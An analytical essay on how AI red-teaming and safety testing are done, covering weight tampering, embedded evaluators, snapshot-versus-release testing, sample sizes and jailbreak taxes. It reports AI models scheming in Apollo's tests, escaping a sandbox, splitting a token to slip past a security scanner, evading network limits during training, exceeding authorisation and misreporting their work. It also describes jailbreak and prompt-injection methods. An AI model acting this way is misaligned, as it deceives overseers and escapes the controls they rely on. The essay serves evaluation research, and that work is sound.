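A thief with the weights can do everything that a white-box tester can. The classifiers, monitoring and account bans stay on the developer's servers, so the thief faces only the safeguards in the weights. The unlearning results suggest that those wouldn't last long. A developer that takes theft seriously therefore has good reason to test fine-tuned copies, as Adler proposes. The chance of theft depends on the company's computer security, which is a different team's responsibility.

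Anyone can modify an open-weight model without having to steal it, so testing one without tampering makes little sense. Yet Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported red teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 didn't include tampering. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss did. *TamperBench* (2026), which offers a common set of tampering attacks for testing models, warns that tampering is getting easier now that people can use cheap forms of fine-tuning or "abliteration", which edits a model to suppress its refusals. It also says the best open-weight models are only several months behind closed ones.

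In all these routes, the attacker is human. If the worry is that the model itself is hiding something, the testers need whatever access will expose the deception, even if customers can only query the model. Outsiders have come closest to such access through the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026.

### What embedded evaluators can see

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that white-box access had "not been piloted by external evaluators on closed source models". Companies had offered more limited access, through token probabilities and fine-tuning on custom data.

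On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic's first named partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties.

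METR has since received much more access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture are off limits.

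The last restriction makes full white-box access unlikely, because activations and gradients reveal a lot about how a model is built. Charnock and colleagues warn that even token probabilities can reveal some of a model's dimensions. METR might still be able to use Anthropic's own interpretability tools without seeing the architecture, but this is unclear from NDTV's report.

Anthropic is also developing three tiers of evaluator, which are separate from the three access levels. An evaluator's tier determines how much of the company it can see and whether it needs permission to publish. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

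OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising "deep access" to resources such as snapshots, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

Most of the access OpenAI is giving outside evaluators is to information, and only some is to a model's internals. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they can query snapshots from the middle of training and see records of the reasoning and rewards from training runs. Querying a snapshot is still black-box access. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, partly by sampling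 snapshots. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates models, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

OpenAI's partnership with Goodfire, an interpretability company, comes closest to the white-box pilot that Charnock and colleagues had in mind. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes researchers working inside OpenAI with access to internal signals from training. They will analyse the models' internal computations and look for known risks and abnormal behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss.

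The January claim is therefore out of date if it means that no outside company has arranged to examine a closed model's internals, but it may still be right about independent evaluation. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some, and OpenAI had earlier discussed buying the company for more than $5 billion. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The announcements describe plans, not completed white-box evaluations.

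Critics say OpenAI's programme also falls well short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that OpenAI chooses which staff some assessors may speak to, and that nobody has explained what Goodfire's "deep access" means. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

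Part of OpenAI's defence came from Lama Ahmad, who was first author on the white paper and now leads the company's work on frontier assurances. She wrote that OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models "most important for assessing key, relevant and timely safety claims". This is consistent with the 2024 white paper, which was about products, because OpenAI's first embedded assessments concern models during training and internal use. But the company now treats deep access as necessary for some safety claims, and a claim that a model isn't deceiving its testers matters just as much once the model has users.

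## Whether findings on an early snapshot hold for the released model

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for deception and sabotage, to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own testing. Apollo advised against deploying that snapshot, either to customers or within Anthropic. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and released a later version, which Apollo hadn't tested.

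### Apollo's advice on the early Opus 4

Apollo put the snapshot in fictional workplaces where deceiving people would help it reach a goal. Apollo calls pursuing a goal covertly in this way "scheming." The snapshot schemed more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when the testers asked follow-up questions.

In one test, the snapshot was working for a fictional farming company and tried to lock in a strategy on animal welfare. It forged a ten-year legal commitment with signatures from regulators and shareholders, drafted a press release, and wrote scripts to restore its "ethical" settings if they disappeared. The plan would probably have failed even in this toy setting, because the snapshot had misconfigured one of the scheduled jobs. Apollo didn't think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe, but advised against deploying it because it schemed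 so often when deception was useful.

Anthropic's own staff had seen much the same behaviour. The company attributed most of it to a known fault that it hadn't yet fixed, which was that the snapshot deferred far too much to harmful system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). When a system prompt cast an early snapshot as a shopping assistant for the dark web, the snapshot tried to find a seller of weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset, but it didn't think the omission was the only cause, so it also changed its training in several other ways.

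Anthropic also had doubts about the tests. Most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none resembled the usual request to be a helpful and honest assistant. Company names like "SocialMedia Co." made the scenarios look artificial. Anthropic still called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

At launch, the company had no results from these tests for the final model. It believed the model would behave roughly like other deployed models in such scenarios, mainly because of its own automated audits, in which an AI agent plays a user and tries to draw out bad behaviour.

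A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article about the launch, liked the system card overall but found it strange that Anthropic hadn't hired Apollo again for the final tests. The reader also thought companies that admit no such risks are far worse.

The complaint seems fair, because when an auditor finds a serious fault, someone independent should normally check the repair. A glaring fault can also hide other problems. Apollo saw some scheming in almost every type of test, and Anthropic could attribute most of it to deference. If something subtler was causing part of it, testers would have been much more likely to notice after Anthropic had fixed the deference.

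### The same tests on the released model

Apollo Research repeated its tests only after customers had the model. Its *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025), published the month after the launch, compared the early snapshot with the released Opus 4 on seven tasks.

In some runs, Apollo gave the model a goal, such as promoting renewable energy, and told it that nothing else mattered. In others, it gave only the goal, or no goal at all in one task about sandbagging. The released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot in runs without the instruction that nothing else mattered. When Apollo included that instruction, the overall rate did not change significantly, because scheming fell in four tasks but rose in three.

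The table puts these results beside Anthropic's own comparisons of early snapshots with the released model.

| Behaviour | Early snapshots | Released Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping an app sell sham medical products | Almost every time | Back to the much lower rate of earlier Claude models |
| Claiming silly or malicious goals | A wide variety | Usually harmless goals, with occasional exceptions |
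| Repeating invented details from published research on deceptive AI | Sometimes | Largely gone |
| Continuing an escape it believes it has already begun | Present | Still largely present |
| Scheming for a plainly stated goal or none (Apollo) | High | About half the earlier rate |
| Scheming when told that nothing else matters (Apollo) | High | No significant change |

Most of the findings that went out of date concern behaviour that Anthropic had trained against. The early finding about continued escapes, by contrast, still mostly held, because ordinary training hardly penalised them and Anthropic added a targeted fix only very late.

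Anthropic's prediction about Apollo's tests was too optimistic if it applied to Anthropic's own models, since the released Opus 4 still schemed more than any Sonnet model even without the forceful wording. The prediction may have been fair for the industry as a whole. Apollo hadn't yet tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when it gave its advice.

The results don't fit Anthropic's explanation very well either. If deference to system prompts had caused most of the scheming, fixing it should have reduced scheming most in the tests with the most forceful prompts, but Apollo found no significant change in those tests. Perhaps Anthropic had taught the model to resist plainly harmful prompts, which wouldn't include an instruction to promote renewable energy. If Apollo had repeated its tests before the launch, Anthropic could have investigated this while there was still time to retrain the model.

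Apollo remains unsure whether its advice was too cautious, partly because its tests don't separate a model's ability to scheme from its inclination to do so. When it gave the advice, it also didn't know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or which safeguards the company planned. Apollo now thinks it should have recommended finding the cause of the scheming and doing more safety training before any deployment. Anthropic did roughly that, but didn't ask Apollo to check the result.

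For dangerous abilities, by contrast, Anthropic tested many snapshots of Opus 4, found that some were better at biology and others at hacking, and gave its decision-makers the scores from all of them. This makes sense for abilities because further training might bring back a dangerous ability that an earlier snapshot had. But to judge behaviour, testers need to use the version that people will use. Some early versions of Opus 4 readily planned terrorist attacks when prompted, and a company that judged each model by its worst snapshot might never release anything.

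### OpenAI's checkpoints and the two versions of o3

A month before the Opus 4 launch, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* reports that testers were alarmed that OpenAI evaluated less advanced versions of its models than it released. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quotes a former technical employee who called it bad practice to release a different model from the one evaluated.

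OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that the company defended its testing of "near final" models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI could settle much of this question by publishing the scores of each checkpoint and final model on the same tests. In one of the few such comparisons it has published, the final o1-preview did far better than a near-final version on high-school hacking challenges. This may be an unusual case, but it shows that readers can't assume a checkpoint's results hold for the released model just because it is described as "near final".

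With o3, the mismatch seems to have gone the other way. ARC Prize, which tests AI systems on abstract puzzles, had tested a version that OpenAI showed in December 2024. After the public release in April, BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quoted ARC Prize as writing that all the released compute tiers (settings for how much computing the model uses) were smaller than the version it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the public o3 for speed and real-world use, so its benchmark scores might differ.

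A customer who bought o3 because of the December score had reason to feel misled. For safety testing, the difference between versions is less worrying when the tested one is more capable, since its scores probably overstate what users can do. But those scores don't show how the public version behaves. A company that tunes a model to be more useful may also make it more likely to take risks, and a high score on puzzles wouldn't reveal this.

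### Why test a snapshot at all

Even though early findings can quickly go out of date, it makes sense to spend some of the testing budget before the release candidate, because some faults can only be fixed by further training. With Opus 4, Anthropic noticed the missing dataset because it investigated an early snapshot, and after several rounds of changes the final model was much harder to lead astray with a harmful system prompt. If the company had waited until the week of the launch, it would have had to delay the release or rely more heavily on safeguards outside the model.

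Another reason is that snapshots may already be in use. Developers give new models to their own staff, often as coding agents with access to internal systems, well before customers get them. Apollo's advice also covered this kind of deployment.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure during limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to Slack, but the contest rules asked for submissions on GitHub. After about an hour, the model found a hole in its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet) and posted its work publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

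On another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A security scanner blocked it for using an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program ran, so that the whole token never appeared in what the scanner checked.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that checks the whole course of a task rather than one action at a time. When it replayed a small set of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity, so it restored limited access. Its definition of low severity is fairly generous and includes an unsuccessful attempt to log in to other employees' machines for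 no good reason.

OpenAI's earlier tests had missed these failures, and choosing a later snapshot probably wouldn't have helped, because those tests suited models that work for shorter periods. Even with the right version, a tester can miss failures by ending the test too soon.

Red teamers who wait for a release candidate also leave the training period untested. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026, an agent that was supposed to be offline during training got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. In August, OpenAI had written that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities. It had slowed down that month to strengthen its research environments, including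 a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it meant to deploy.

Developers therefore need to do some testing before staff use a model widely, and to have containment and monitoring that work during training. Red teamers who start with the release candidate are too late to help with either.

### When the newer model is worse

Later versions aren't always safer, but GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test that OpenAI built from the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Sol went beyond the systems it was allowed to touch in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0%.

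Less than a month later, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but doesn't name them. In tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation.

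Jain said the model had also become less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to balance making the model persistent against stopping it from doing things nobody had authorised.

If OpenAI had assumed that GPT-6 Astra's good results would carry over to the new version, it might have released a model that was worse at keeping within bounds. Testing the new version stopped a launch, which none of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed had done. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, so it could have decided differently without an outsider knowing.

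In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is the company's first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. The three Astra models came out or were due out within about three months, so a long red-teaming campaign by outside testers could easily finish after the model they were testing had been replaced.

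### A long test or a late version

Outside testers want plenty of time and the version closest to release, but it is hard to give them both. Suppose a developer finishes training and wants to launch two weeks later. A test lasting 20 business days, the EU code's example, would take four weeks. The developer can delay the launch, shorten the test, or start the test on an earlier snapshot.

Delaying the release is the cleanest answer, but it doesn't remove the problem. If the testers find a serious fault in the third week and the developer retrains the model, nobody has tested the new version. Testing each new version for another four weeks could delay the release for a very long time.

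Testing an earlier snapshot carefully may be better than rushing through the final one, depending on how much training remains. If the developer has finished safety training and makes only small adjustments afterwards, most findings should hold. They are much less likely to hold if a third of post-training remains, because a model learns much of how to behave during that stage. A large safety margin also helps. If a snapshot is very bad at planning a biological attack, a modest amount of extra training is unlikely to make it dangerous, but a snapshot just below the danger threshold needs another test.

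For most launches, a sensible plan would be a long campaign on a late snapshot, followed by a shorter repeat on the release candidate. The people who found the faults, or at least someone else outside the company, should run the repeat. They would rerun the tests that produced serious findings and spend some time on new attacks, especially on anything the developer had changed. The hard part is deciding how many attempts are enough.

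### How many attempts a repeat test needs

Suppose the testers make 100 attempts on the repaired model and see no failures. The true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a model that fails 3% of the time has roughly a 5% chance of getting through 100 independent attempts without failing:

(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If each attempt succeeds 3% of the time, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 78% chance of at least one success.

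To show that a repair worked, testers have to compare the old version with the new one. Suppose the failure rate was 10% and is now 3%. To detect this drop, they need about 190 attempts on each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.10 − 0.03)² ≈ 190

n is the number of attempts per version. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there isn't one (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). With 30 attempts per version, the testers would expect three failures on the old version and one on the new, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

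The number of attempts needed to detect a drop in a failure rate depends on how common the failure is. Detecting a fall from 40% to 20% takes about 80 attempts per version, but detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300. Retesting a problem as common as the scheming in the early Opus 4 therefore takes relatively few attempts.

Testers who compare two versions of a model on seven independent tasks, each at 5% significance, have about a 30% chance of seeing at least one change that isn't real. Apollo partly avoided this by pooling the results from its seven tasks and comparing the overall rates, though a pooled rate can hide much worse results on one task.

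All this assumes that the attempts are independent. A hundred slight rewordings of one request are closer to a single attempt than to a hundred. OpenAI's replay of its internal incidents had a different weakness. The company notes that the model wouldn't necessarily take the same bad action each time, because of randomness and because the replays didn't perfectly copy the original situations. A single replay without the bad action is therefore weak evidence that the model wouldn't take it, and OpenAI doesn't report how many replays it ran for each incident.

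Long tasks make it harder to run enough attempts. The model that escaped its sandbox worked for about an hour before finding the hole, so running 190 such attempts one after another would take about eight days. A company can run them in parallel, but a person or another model still has to read long records of what happened.

These failure rates cover only the kinds of attack that the testers tried, however large the sample, and an attacker can try others. Repeating OpenAI's older tests any number of times would not have uncovered the trick with the divided token unless one of those tests gave the model a reason to try it.

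A model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to a new type. An early version of GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red teamer, found an attack that plants text imitating a model's own reasoning, and it worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. A team could have run 10,000 older attacks on GPT-5.1 without success and learned nothing about this one. The calculation is still useful for checking a repair, but testers shouldn't quote the 3% figure as a limit on the risk from all attacks.

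### What to disclose about the version

Readers can't judge whether a finding still applies unless they know what the developer changed after the test. When OpenAI released the full o1 model, thezvi complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the data in the system card didn't reflect that model. Testers in the earlier o1 campaign had received a series of snapshots, so readers needed to know which snapshot each result came from.

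Anthropic did better with Opus 4. Its system card gives results for the final model unless it specifies otherwise, labels Apollo's findings as coming from an early snapshot, and states that nobody had repeated them. Critics could complain only because Anthropic admitted this, and a company shouldn't look worse for admitting it. But "early" is vague. Apollo might have tested the snapshot weeks or months before the final version, and a reader would weigh those cases differently.

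A short note beside each outside finding would be enough. An invented example might read:

> The testers used snapshot 14, saved on 3 April after two of four rounds of safety training, with the classifiers off. We later added training on harmful system prompts. The testers repeated five of their seven tests on the release version, with 200 attempts per test. We did not repeat the other two.

The note gives the snapshot's date and place in training, the safeguards that were on, the later changes, and the number of repeat attempts. It also includes what the developer left out, the item companies will be least keen to publish. It should also include any differences from the product's system prompt or available tools. None of this requires publishing the weights or explaining how the training works.

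Testers need most of these details before they write their advice. If Apollo had known that Anthropic had not yet addressed the deference to system prompts, it might have given the more specific advice it now prefers.

Developers should also update the note when the model changes after launch, although listing every small adjustment would soon make the note unreadable. A reasonable threshold would be any change large enough for the developer to rerun its own safety tests.

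### Whether GPT-Red can make repeat tests routine

Repeating a test mostly takes people's time, and automation is the obvious way to reduce that time. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack other models. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. Training rewarded it for causing failures, and rewarded a group of defending models for resisting the attacks and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

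GPT-Red found a successful prompt injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it hadn't trained on, compared with 13% for human red teamers. Only 0.05% of its direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. To rule out a rate that low with a repeat test, a team would need about 6,000 attempts with no successful injection. A program could run that many attempts on every snapshot fairly routinely, which would be absurd to ask of people.

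GPT-Red also gives some evidence that attacks can carry over from a test copy to the real product. It practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the live machine. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. However, the simulation closely resembled the real system, and an early snapshot may be much less similar to the released model.

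The 0.05% figure should be read with some caution, because OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and a model should do well against an attacker that helped to train it. Some of the improvement probably reflects general resistance, since scores on several other tests also improved. But a repeat test should include an attacker that played no part in the model's training. OpenAI may already do something like this, since it ran new rounds of automated red teaming for GPT-6 Astra with its latest internal attackers.

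Testing for prompt injection is also unusually easy to automate, because a program can check whether the agent sent a file or changed a price. For a biological protocol, someone has to judge whether the instructions would work. Testing for scheming requires believable situations, and more attempts won't help if the model recognises all of them as tests. The most troublesome behaviours in Opus 4 and GPT-6.1 Astra were not prompt injections, so GPT-Red, as OpenAI describes it, wouldn't have replaced the tests that found them.

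Outside testers can't run GPT-Red because OpenAI keeps it internal so that attackers can't use it. That is a good reason, but it means that the tests that are easy to repeat are, for now, mostly ones that OpenAI runs on its own models. OpenAI could let a body such as UK AISI choose the scenarios and see the results without giving it GPT-Red's weights.

Repeat tests for prompt injection already seem to take little enough computing to run on every snapshot that staff or customers will use. Training GPT-Red took as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, but that training is already done. OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party red teamers alongside GPT-Red, and running the old attacks automatically would leave them more of their few days with the release candidate to look for new ones.

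## How results with and without safeguards should be read together

When a red team gets no useful answers from a release candidate, the safeguards may have worked or the model may lack the capability to help. If a helpful-only model writes a workable protocol, the developer still doesn't know how long it would take to get past the release candidate's safeguards.

### Four combinations of ability and refusal

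Bowen and colleagues want companies to report results both with and without safeguards, and they explain what each combination implies for a release. In an API release, customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

| Dangerous ability without safeguards | Refusal with safeguards | API release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | Strong | Probably safe | Probably safe |
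| None found | Weak | May be safe, but later models need better safeguards | May be safe |
| Found | Strong | May be safe with restrictions | Unsafe |
| Found | Weak | Unsafe until the safeguards improve | Unsafe |

Whether to release a model's weights openly depends almost entirely on its abilities, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals. For an API release, the results with and without safeguards both matter. If a model has dangerous abilities and refuses reliably, Bowen and colleagues also recommend that the developer protect the weights from theft and hold back any fine-tuning service until the service's safeguards are highly reliable.

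Bowen and colleagues argue that testing refusals is useful even when a developer can make an inability argument, because tests on a harmless model show whether the safeguards are likely to work on a later, more dangerous one. A bad result is probably more useful here than a good one, because it gives the company an obvious problem to fix, while refusals that work on this year's model may not work after a new round of training.

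The table also treats ability and refusal as yes-or-no questions, while tests produce percentages. Someone has to choose the cutoffs.

### How four models from 2024 compared

Bowen and colleagues tested their scheme on o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' ability with WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The questions test knowledge that could help someone do harm, but they are mild enough that the released models almost never refuse them.

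GPT-4o rewrote the questions as open-ended requests, and the refusal test used the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. An automated grader then judged whether each model complied.

| Model | Correct on WMDP-Chem | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If 60% accuracy on WMDP-Chem is unacceptably high, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, o1 was suitable for release through an API, and the other two models might have been safe to release even as open weights. If anything up to 80% is acceptable, all four could be released, and GPT-4o's weak refusals are a warning about future models. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, describes its cutoffs of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance as arbitrary.

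The measurements are also rough. A model that complied with 5 of the 39 requests would score 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 27%, so its true compliance rate could be above or below the 20% cutoff. The experiment as described didn't include jailbreaks, so a low score shows that a model refuses plain requests but doesn't show whether it would resist jailbreaks.

Multiple-choice scores may also overstate how much a model can help. In Bowen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the original Llama 3.1 70B answered 64% of the multiple-choice questions correctly but only 15% of the open-ended ones. Fine-tuning it to stop refusing cut its refusal rate on the open-ended questions from 46% to 8%, yet it still answered only 15% of them correctly. Taken at face value, this means the model was no more useful even though it refused less. But Bowen and colleagues trusted the multiple-choice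 scores more, because their automated grader was inconsistent.

### OpenAI's scores for o1-preview and o1-mini

OpenAI had versions of o1-preview and o1-mini with less safety training. Its September 2024 system card reports scores for both models before and after mitigation, often on the same tests.

| Test | o1-preview before | o1-preview after | o1-mini before | o1-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
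| Conning GPT-4o into making a payment | 25.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% | 0.7% |
| Tricking GPT-4o into saying a codeword | 49.8% | 49.0% | 48.1% | 38.9% |
| Writing a more persuasive reply than a random person | 75.7% | 81.8% | 68.4% | 69.5% |
| Hard-to-find biological know-how | 69.1% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Fixing faults in laboratory protocols | 74.5% | 73.1% | 63.9% | 67.6% |

Scores dropped most on the payment test, which OpenAI attributes mainly to refusals. The released o1-mini probably could still run a con but usually refused. The biology scores hardly changed. For a separate set of long biological-threat questions, OpenAI published overall comparisons with human experts only for the pre-mitigation models, because the released ones consistently refused at certain stages.

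Bowen and colleagues define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing. They praise OpenAI for reporting both pre- and post-mitigation results, but OpenAI's pre-mitigation models don't meet that definition. On OpenAI's standard test of disallowed requests, the pre-mitigation o1-mini gave a safe response at least 99% of the time in every category, which seems implausible for a model that refuses nothing. The pre-mitigation o1-preview ranged from 57% to 100%. OpenAI writes that these versions lacked the "additional safety training" given to the launch candidates, which suggests that they had already had some. Comparing the two sets of results therefore shows the effect of the last part of the safety training and may understate the effect of the whole.

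SecureBio's 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra used versions that differ more clearly, a helpful-only checkpoint and a configuration with safeguards. The results suggest that Astra has considerable ability in biology and that its safeguards miss about one forbidden request in six. But SecureBio measured ability and refusal on different tasks, so its figures can't show how often a user would get working help.

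### Two ways to reach 10%

Suppose a company does measure both on the same dangerous tasks. It has two invented models. Attackers get past Model A's safeguards in 25% of attempts, and without safeguards Model A can do 40% of the tasks. About 10% of attempts should then succeed:

0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10

Attackers get past Model B's safeguards in only 10% of attempts, but Model B can do every task:

0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10

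A red team that tested only the protected versions would report the same 10% for both. The models would respond very differently to later events:

| Event | Success rate, Model A | Success rate, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10% | 10% |
| A new jailbreak gets past the safeguards in 90% of attempts | 36% | 90% |
| A thief takes the weights and removes the refusals | 40% | 100% |
| An update doubles the share of tasks the model can do, up to 100% | 20% | 10% |

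The company should strengthen Model A's safeguards, which fail often, and measure the model's ability again after every update. Model B's safeguards are better, but nothing else limits the harm it could do, so the company should put more effort into protecting the weights, watching for new jailbreaks and responding to them quickly. It might also try to remove some of the model's dangerous knowledge.

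Multiplying the two rates assumes they are independent, meaning that the model is just as good at the tasks that get past its safeguards as at the rest. This may well be false. A model might be most likely to refuse the tasks it is best at, or a classifier might miss the specialised requests that the model is good at. If every attempt that got past Model A's safeguards involved a task it could do, the success rate would be 25%. If none did, it would be zero. Model B's rate would be 10% either way, because it can do every task.

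The pass rate in this calculation must also count every answer the safeguards let through, useful or not. If the red team counted only harmful answers, its figure already reflects the model's ability. Multiplying Model A's 10% by 40% would then count that ability twice and give 4%, which understates the risk.

Published success rates often leave unclear what counted as a success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then attacked two small Llama models and ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses. The attack's success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator. Llama 2 looked less vulnerable than Llama 3 under one evaluator and more vulnerable under another, though the second difference wasn't significant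 after correction for multiple tests.

Some of the evaluators measured different things. One looked only for refusal phrases, so it would count an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla as a successful request for fake news. Others looked for unsafe text. By the first author's labels, the attack worked on 4.2% of Llama 2's responses and 5.0% of Llama 3's. One person's labels aren't definitive, but a reader should at least find out what a paper counted as success before combining its results with those of other papers.

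### When a jailbreak makes the model worse

Independence can also fail because of the attack itself. A prompt that gets past the safeguards may confuse the model or distract it from the task. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's original accuracy that it loses under attack, counting only the answers that get through. With the tax included, the calculation becomes:

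success rate = pass rate × ability without safeguards × (1 − tax)

Measuring the jailbreak tax requires questions with known answers and a version of the model that doesn't refuse them. Bomb-making instructions are hard to grade, and outsiders rarely have access to the unprotected model. Nikolić and colleagues got around this by making models refuse questions that are easy to grade, mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. Sometimes they told or trained the model to refuse the subject. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded math questions to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's existing safety training would make it refuse. They then tried eight kinds of jailbreak and compared the answers with those of the original model.

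The tax varied widely between jailbreaks. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works, reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, caused very little loss. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak got past the safeguards and how much it reduced the model's ability, so a red team can't infer the tax from the pass rate. With a 92% tax, Model A's success rate would fall from 10% to 0.8%.

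Newer results give a developer less reason to take comfort from this. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. It used five science benchmarks and took the best of ten prompting strategies for each jailbreak, as a persistent attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, thinking for as long as it could, lost 7.7%. Those losses would leave Model A's success rate at 6.7% and 9.2%, respectively.

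The two papers report different results on whether the tax is smaller for more capable models. Nikolić and colleagues found similar taxes in Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The choice of attacks may partly explain the difference. Of the 28 jailbreaks used on the Claude models, 19 hid the request in a cipher, and Opus 4.5 could decode some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Being better at decoding ciphers wouldn't reduce the tax from PAIR, which doesn't use one.

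The two papers also disagree about whether the tax rises with difficulty. Nikolić and colleagues saw no clear rise on harder mathematics. Zhu and colleagues found that, across all models, performance fell 21.8% on the benchmark needing the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one needing the least. They treat this as suggestive because they had only five benchmarks.

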